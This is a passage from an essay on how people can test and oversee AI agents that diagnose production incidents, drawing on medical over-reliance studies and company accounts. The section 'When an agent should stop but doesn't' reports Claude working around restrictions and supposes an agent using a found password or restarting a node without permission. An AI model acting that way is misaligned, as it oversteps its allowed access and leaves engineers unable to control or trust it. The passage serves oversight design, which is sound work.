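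A deeper objection is that a failure may have no single cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied how complex systems fail, argued that serious failures happen only when several faults combine, none of them enough alone, so naming one as the root cause is a judgment made afterwards. In the shop, the slow disk mattered because no alarm caught it, the database had no second copy on another machine, and checkout waited as long as payments took. The Etsy outage also needed several conditions, which were a closed shop, a blog post that linked to it and a system that didn't keep copies of errors.

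Grading rules can instead treat the official answer as the only correct diagnosis. Clark and colleagues use a checklist to grade whether a diagnosis names the component the official answer treats as the fault's origin, and whether it avoids blaming components the official answer leaves out. An agent that blamed the shop's missing alarm could lose credit on both criteria, though an engineer might find its answer more useful than "replace the disk".

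Part of the disagreement disappears if testers ask a narrower question. If a tester slowed the disk at 14:05 and confirmed that this slowed the pages, "What changed at 14:05?" has a definite answer. "What should we change so that this doesn't happen again?" has several answers, and the objection is strongest against tests that grade it as if it had only one. Even the narrower question can't always be used with real incidents. *Diviner* points out that reports written after an incident often mix what people knew at the time with what they learned later, and that some incidents never get a definite cause.

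For the broader question, the test could accept several answers. The tester should list them before any agent runs, because otherwise they might be tempted to add whatever a favoured agent said. Engineers could then review unlisted answers without knowing which agent gave them. A long list makes guessing easier, so the tester should report how often a random guess would succeed.

A panel of engineers could instead award partial credit, as in a script concordance test. The panel should not help write the questions. *Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a test whose scoring came from 13 geriatricians who had not helped write it. But a panel can share a mistake. If the 12 participants in the valve case had been the panel, the wrong diagnosis, with eight votes, would have earned full credit, and the correct diagnosis, with four, would have earned half. Even the four experts split evenly.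 Panels are therefore better suited to questions of judgment, such as which weakness to fix first, than to facts the tester already knows from having injected the fault.

Neither remedy fully removes the test writer's assumptions. Someone still decides which complaints to include, which clues are misleading and which engineers sit on the panel. If the engineers all work on databases, none of them may be qualified to confirm an agent's finding that the complaints come from a confusing new page layout. It would help to recruit people from customer support and design as well as engineering, and to have different teams write the incidents and the list of accepted answers.

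## How can people oversee an agent's diagnosis?

Suppose the shop's agent reads "Customers are complaining about the site" and reports that the advertising service is failing. It quotes 400 error messages from that afternoon, links to the query that found them and recommends restarting the service. The engineer on call opens the link and confirms that every message is real. The report is true, but it omits the slow disk and the fact that the advertising service logs errors every day.

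The engineer has checked the agent's claims but not its decisions about what the complaint meant, which services to examine and which results to mention. Those decisions shape what the engineer sees of the incident. If the agent leaves something out, a vague opening report makes the omission harder to notice. Someone who has read the node alert will wonder why the agent doesn't mention the disk, but the complaint gives the engineer nothing to compare with the agent's account. The fault-tree experiments suggest that few people would spot the omission unprompted.

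### Doctors who receive a model's advice

Comparable trials with engineers seem to be lacking, so most of the evidence comes from medicine. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores for diagnostic reasoning of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with a model's help, whether the model gave its opinion before or after theirs. But together they still did not clearly beat the model alone.

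Averages like these can hide what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their answers. The table is calculated from the counts in the paper.

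| Model's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

The advice raised the physicians' overall score, although they would have scored higher, at 87.5%, by always accepting it. But a reviewer's job is to catch wrong answers, and in the 92 cases where the advice was wrong, the physicians did worse after reading it than before.

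Whether physicians kept a correct answer after receiving wrong advice depended largely on whether they thought a cited source supported the model. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source did, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to see support. Trusting the sources was reasonable, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting source and on 66% of the others. An engineer who follows an agent's links is in a similar position. The links make the diagnosis more credible, but an agent can also cite 400 real error messages in support of a wrong diagnosis.

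Physicians might also improve just by taking a second look, and the study had no group that reconsidered their diagnosis without advice. But in the 44 cases where the physician and the model were both wrong, no physician then found the right answer, so reconsidering probably explains little of the gain.

In this study, correct advice raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 18. If those effects held elsewhere, a model would have to be right more than about 53% of the time to do more good than harm. The best model in ORCA-Bench found every root cause in only 25% of medium-difficulty incidents. Engineers who knew this would presumably trust the agent less than the physicians trusted their model, so its advice would affect their accuracy differently.

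A good record can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience gave some protection, as it did when a family doctor supplied the wrong diagnosis.

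Explaining biased advice doesn't reliably stop it from misleading people. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians became less accurate when Jabbour and colleagues gave them systematically biased recommendations, and that visual explanations did not prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it.

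The doctors in these studies could read the case or see the image themselves. An engineer who reads only the agent's report hasn't seen the underlying evidence, and so may find a wrong diagnosis even harder to reject. But the engineer can run a new query, which a doctor answering a fixed question can't do.

### What companies let their agents do

Companies already use agents to investigate real incidents, though many of the published accounts come from people with something to sell. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that is built on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, and handles Kiro's alarms. One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, and the engineer on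 call read it and replied with one sentence.

The team restricts what the agent can change. The agent has read-only access to Amazon cloud accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only look things up. Every claim it posts links to the query behind it. When a judgment is ambiguous, the system consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This can expose mistakes peculiar to one model, but if all three are given only the evidence the first agent collected, they may also frame the problem the way it did.

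Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis that night. Yet its diagnosis named two possible causes, a software bug and a change in capacity, and the engineer had to decide what to do. The agent may well have been right to leave the question open, but an engineer who decides from the finished report alone is trusting the agent to have found the right two causes.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London conference in 2026, Alex Palcuie said that Claude can't yet handle incidents by itself. He keeps Claude running at Anthropic, which sells it. He considers Claude "superhuman" at gathering information from logs and metrics, but much less reliable at working out what the information means.

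His best example is an incident on New Year's Eve, when server errors began to rise. Claude traced them to code that failed on requests containing exactly 22 images. It then noticed that about 200 accounts were sending these requests, and that they were among roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way at about the same time. It concluded that this was fraud and that the errors were only a side effect. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and not called the team that deals with account abuse. In this case, the agent understood the problem better, and a reviewer who insisted on treating it as just a bug would have made the diagnosis worse.

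Palcuie's main example of failure involves a cache, a store of partial results that saves Claude's servers from processing a whole prompt again for each new word. If the servers lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once, so requests and errors rise together. Each time Palcuie showed Claude a graph of this, it attributed the errors to the extra requests and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He says a written note teaches Claude about this fault, but it still confuses correlation with cause in other situations. He also expects a new colleague would immediately believe Claude's explanation.

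Palcuie described models from early 2026, and newer ones may make this mistake less often. The two examples still show why a reviewer can't rely on an agent's past successes. An engineer impressed by the fraud investigation could easily accept the advice to add servers, much as the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions after ten right ones.

Some companies let agents do more. LaunchDarkly, which sells tools to software developers, describes three agents that turn an alert into a proposed code change. One reviews the plan before another writes the fix, and the engineer on call is notified when the proposal is ready. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that the company NeuBird puts its agent in charge of the incident and brings in people when it needs their judgment. NeuBird's president says the agent can help build and distribute a security patch,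 with the customer's approvals, within "milliseconds to seconds". Nobody can read a proposal that quickly, so approvals at that speed must be rules that somebody wrote beforehand.

### Repairing a system before knowing the cause

Engineers often have good reason to restore service before they understand a fault. When an incident begins just after a software release that is easy to reverse, Palcuie recommends reversing the release and seeing whether the errors stop. A wrong guess does little harm, and the result is useful evidence.

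An agent may also be confident about a repair without being sure of the cause. Moving the shop's database to another machine should help if anything about the storage node is slow, whether the fault is in the disk or its controller. The agent's report should therefore state its confidence in the repair and in the diagnosis separately. Otherwise, people may assume the diagnosis was right once the pages recover, even though agents in SREGym often repaired faults they had misdiagnosed.

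A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a harmful repair. Adding servers after a cache failure, for example, costs money without restoring the cache. Some repairs destroy the evidence that engineers would need to correct the diagnosis. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes in a blog post that engineers lose critical data when Kubernetes deletes a pod, the unit in which it runs programs. The problem is real, though AWS has an interest in raising it because it sells an agent that collects such data automatically. If the shop's agent wiped and rebuilt the storage node, the disk's own error records might disappear, and nobody could tell whether other machines had the same fault.

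The harness could save the relevant logs, metrics and settings before each change. This might take seconds for a small service, but copying everything for a large database could prolong the outage, so the engineers would need to decide in advance which records to keep.

### When an agent should stop but doesn't

A rule against making changes helps only if the agent obeys it or can't get around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites and servers that the company had not intended, including submitting a sensitive form and getting around restrictions on data. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that, in most cases, Claude cannot complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

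Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it was investigating its own product. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not publish the number of incidents or how many records it had searched. Anthropic's report therefore shows that this behaviour happens but not how often. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch the behaviour.

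An open-ended diagnosis gives an agent many opportunities to behave this way, although the report isn't about incident response. An agent asked why customers are complaining has no test that passes when the work is done, so it can always find somewhere else to look. If it doesn't have permission to read the storage node's metrics, it should report that it couldn't examine the node. A persistent agent might instead use a password it found in a settings file, or restart the node to see what happens.

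The engineer might then receive a correct diagnosis without learning how the agent obtained it. To prevent this, the system's permissions should enforce the restrictions, because an instruction such as "do not change anything" works only if the agent follows it. The harness should also show the engineer every request the system refused and what the agent did next. The instructions should make clear that "I could not check this" is an acceptable answer, so that the agent doesn't have to choose between breaking a rule and failing the task.

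### Showing what the agent left out

A more informative report would list the causes the agent rejected and the evidence it didn't check. For the shop, it might contain the following.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning of the complaint | Slow pages. Prices and refused cards not checked. |
| Diagnosis | Something beneath the orders database has been slow since 14:05. |
| Rejected cause | Advertising: it logged as many errors yesterday, when pages were fast. |
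| Unchecked evidence | The storage node's disk: access refused. |
| What would change the diagnosis | A normal response time from the disk. |

*JustDiag!* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that also reports evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, but warns that engineers could trust it too much. The warning seems justified. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 percentage points better than those who received no advice, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 9 points better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These studies tested only one part of the proposal, the list of rival answers. A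 list of unchecked evidence might help more because it shows the reader where to look.

People could also trust a detailed report more than they should. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors are often sceptical of a model because they can't see how it obtained the evidence for its diagnosis. Showing them how would reduce their scepticism whether or not the model had looked in the right places.

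The agent can't list evidence it never thought of, so the harness should produce that part of the report. The harness already has a record of every query and could compare it with a map of the system. In the shop, the resulting list would show that the agent queried advertising 12 times and never queried the storage node. On a system with thousands of components, the list would have to include only those connected to the symptom, or it would be too long to read. Producing the list would take almost no time, but it would miss causes that aren't on the map, such as a confusing page layout.

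### Asking the reviewer first

As another precaution, the engineer can form an opinion before seeing the agent's diagnosis. This is a cognitive forcing method, meaning one that makes people think before they accept advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that such methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, but often made the software less pleasant and harder to use.

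Forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect people from following a model's wrong answer. Participants in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered alone first, but they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions led people to query the model's reasoning, but they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Showing people the model's confidence worked better, though an agent that is confidently wrong about a cache would still mislead them.

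A full second investigation by the engineer could double the work. Writing down what the complaint might mean and which two things to check first would take only a minute or two, and the engineer could do it while the agent was still working. But requiring this before the engineer sees the agent's work conflicts with one of the main attractions of using an agent. Palcuie starts Claude when an alert arrives, so that an engineer who reaches a computer five or ten minutes later finds much of the information ready. A team could keep that benefit by having the agent show its measurements at once and its diagnosis only after the engineer had written something down. The measurements would still reflect the agent's interpretation of the complaint, because the agent would have chosen them.

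The agent could ask the engineer a smaller question, such as "Is 200 milliseconds a normal response time for this disk?", instead of asking whether the diagnosis is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers did not show the same tendency to follow its mistakes. An engineer could answer such a question in seconds, but the agent would have to identify the disk as worth asking about.

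### Approvals and set points for asking

Requiring approval before each change is the simplest safeguard to enforce. If 3.1% of tool calls do more than read, as on the Kiro team, an investigation with 100 calls would need about three approvals. If an engineer took five minutes over each, they would add 15 minutes to an investigation that otherwise takes less than 14. The agent could save time by submitting one plan for all three changes. The team could also approve easily reversed changes in advance, so that the engineer reviews only those that delete data or interrupt customers.

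None of the trials described here tested whether approvals catch wrong diagnoses. An engineer asked to approve "restart advertising" can judge whether the restart is dangerous without knowing whether advertising is at fault. Approval is therefore more reliable for limiting the damage from a wrong diagnosis than for correcting the diagnosis. The request would be more useful if the agent also stated what should happen if the diagnosis is right (for example, pages should become fast again within two minutes) and what it will do if that doesn't happen.

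People could also require an agent to consult them at set points in an investigation. This would be useful when the agent interprets a vague complaint, when two possible causes remain and call for different repairs, and when it can't reach evidence it needs. Scale AI tested coding agents under rules that required them to ask a person for missing information. Codex responded to the rules much more readily than Claude Code. Even with the best instructions, every agent did substantially worse than when it had all the information from the start.

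The harness should therefore trigger these questions where it can. It can detect a refused query or an upcoming risky change, but it can't easily detect that an agent has misunderstood a complaint. It could avoid that problem by asking what the complaint means at the start of every vague incident, which would add one interruption per incident. More questions would be more disruptive, especially at night, when a tired engineer may approve anything to get back to sleep. Anoop Deoras of AWS told Fortune (2026) that "we don't want to overwhelm" the people who use agents.

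Palcuie uses a gentler version for the reports his team writes after incidents. Claude inserts a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and the report becomes official only after someone has resolved every to-do. This review takes time after the outage rather than during it. The to-dos don't flag errors where Claude isn't uncertain, and Palcuie warns that Claude tends to jump to a single root cause in these reports. He therefore also insists that a person review the whole document.

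### Keeping reviewers able to disagree

All these measures need engineers who can recognise a wrong diagnosis, and using agents may leave fewer of them. Palcuie worries that if Claude finds the fault and suggests the repair, an engineer who only approves it learns nothing. Junior staff would lose the easy incidents they now practise on. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones, so a team that stops training engineers to diagnose faults themselves may also become worse at rejecting an agent's wrong diagnoses.

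Teams could use practice incidents to maintain those skills and test their oversight. An engineer would investigate some faults alone and review an agent's report on others, with some reports deliberately wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts two kinds of mistake that such an exercise should record: missing errors in a faulty answer, and doubting or needlessly correcting a sound one. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every wrong diagnosis but would also have dismissed Claude's discovery of the fraud. If each engineer spent an hour a month on these exercises, a team of eight would spend about 96 hours a year and would learn, before a real outage, which reports its engineers accept too easily.
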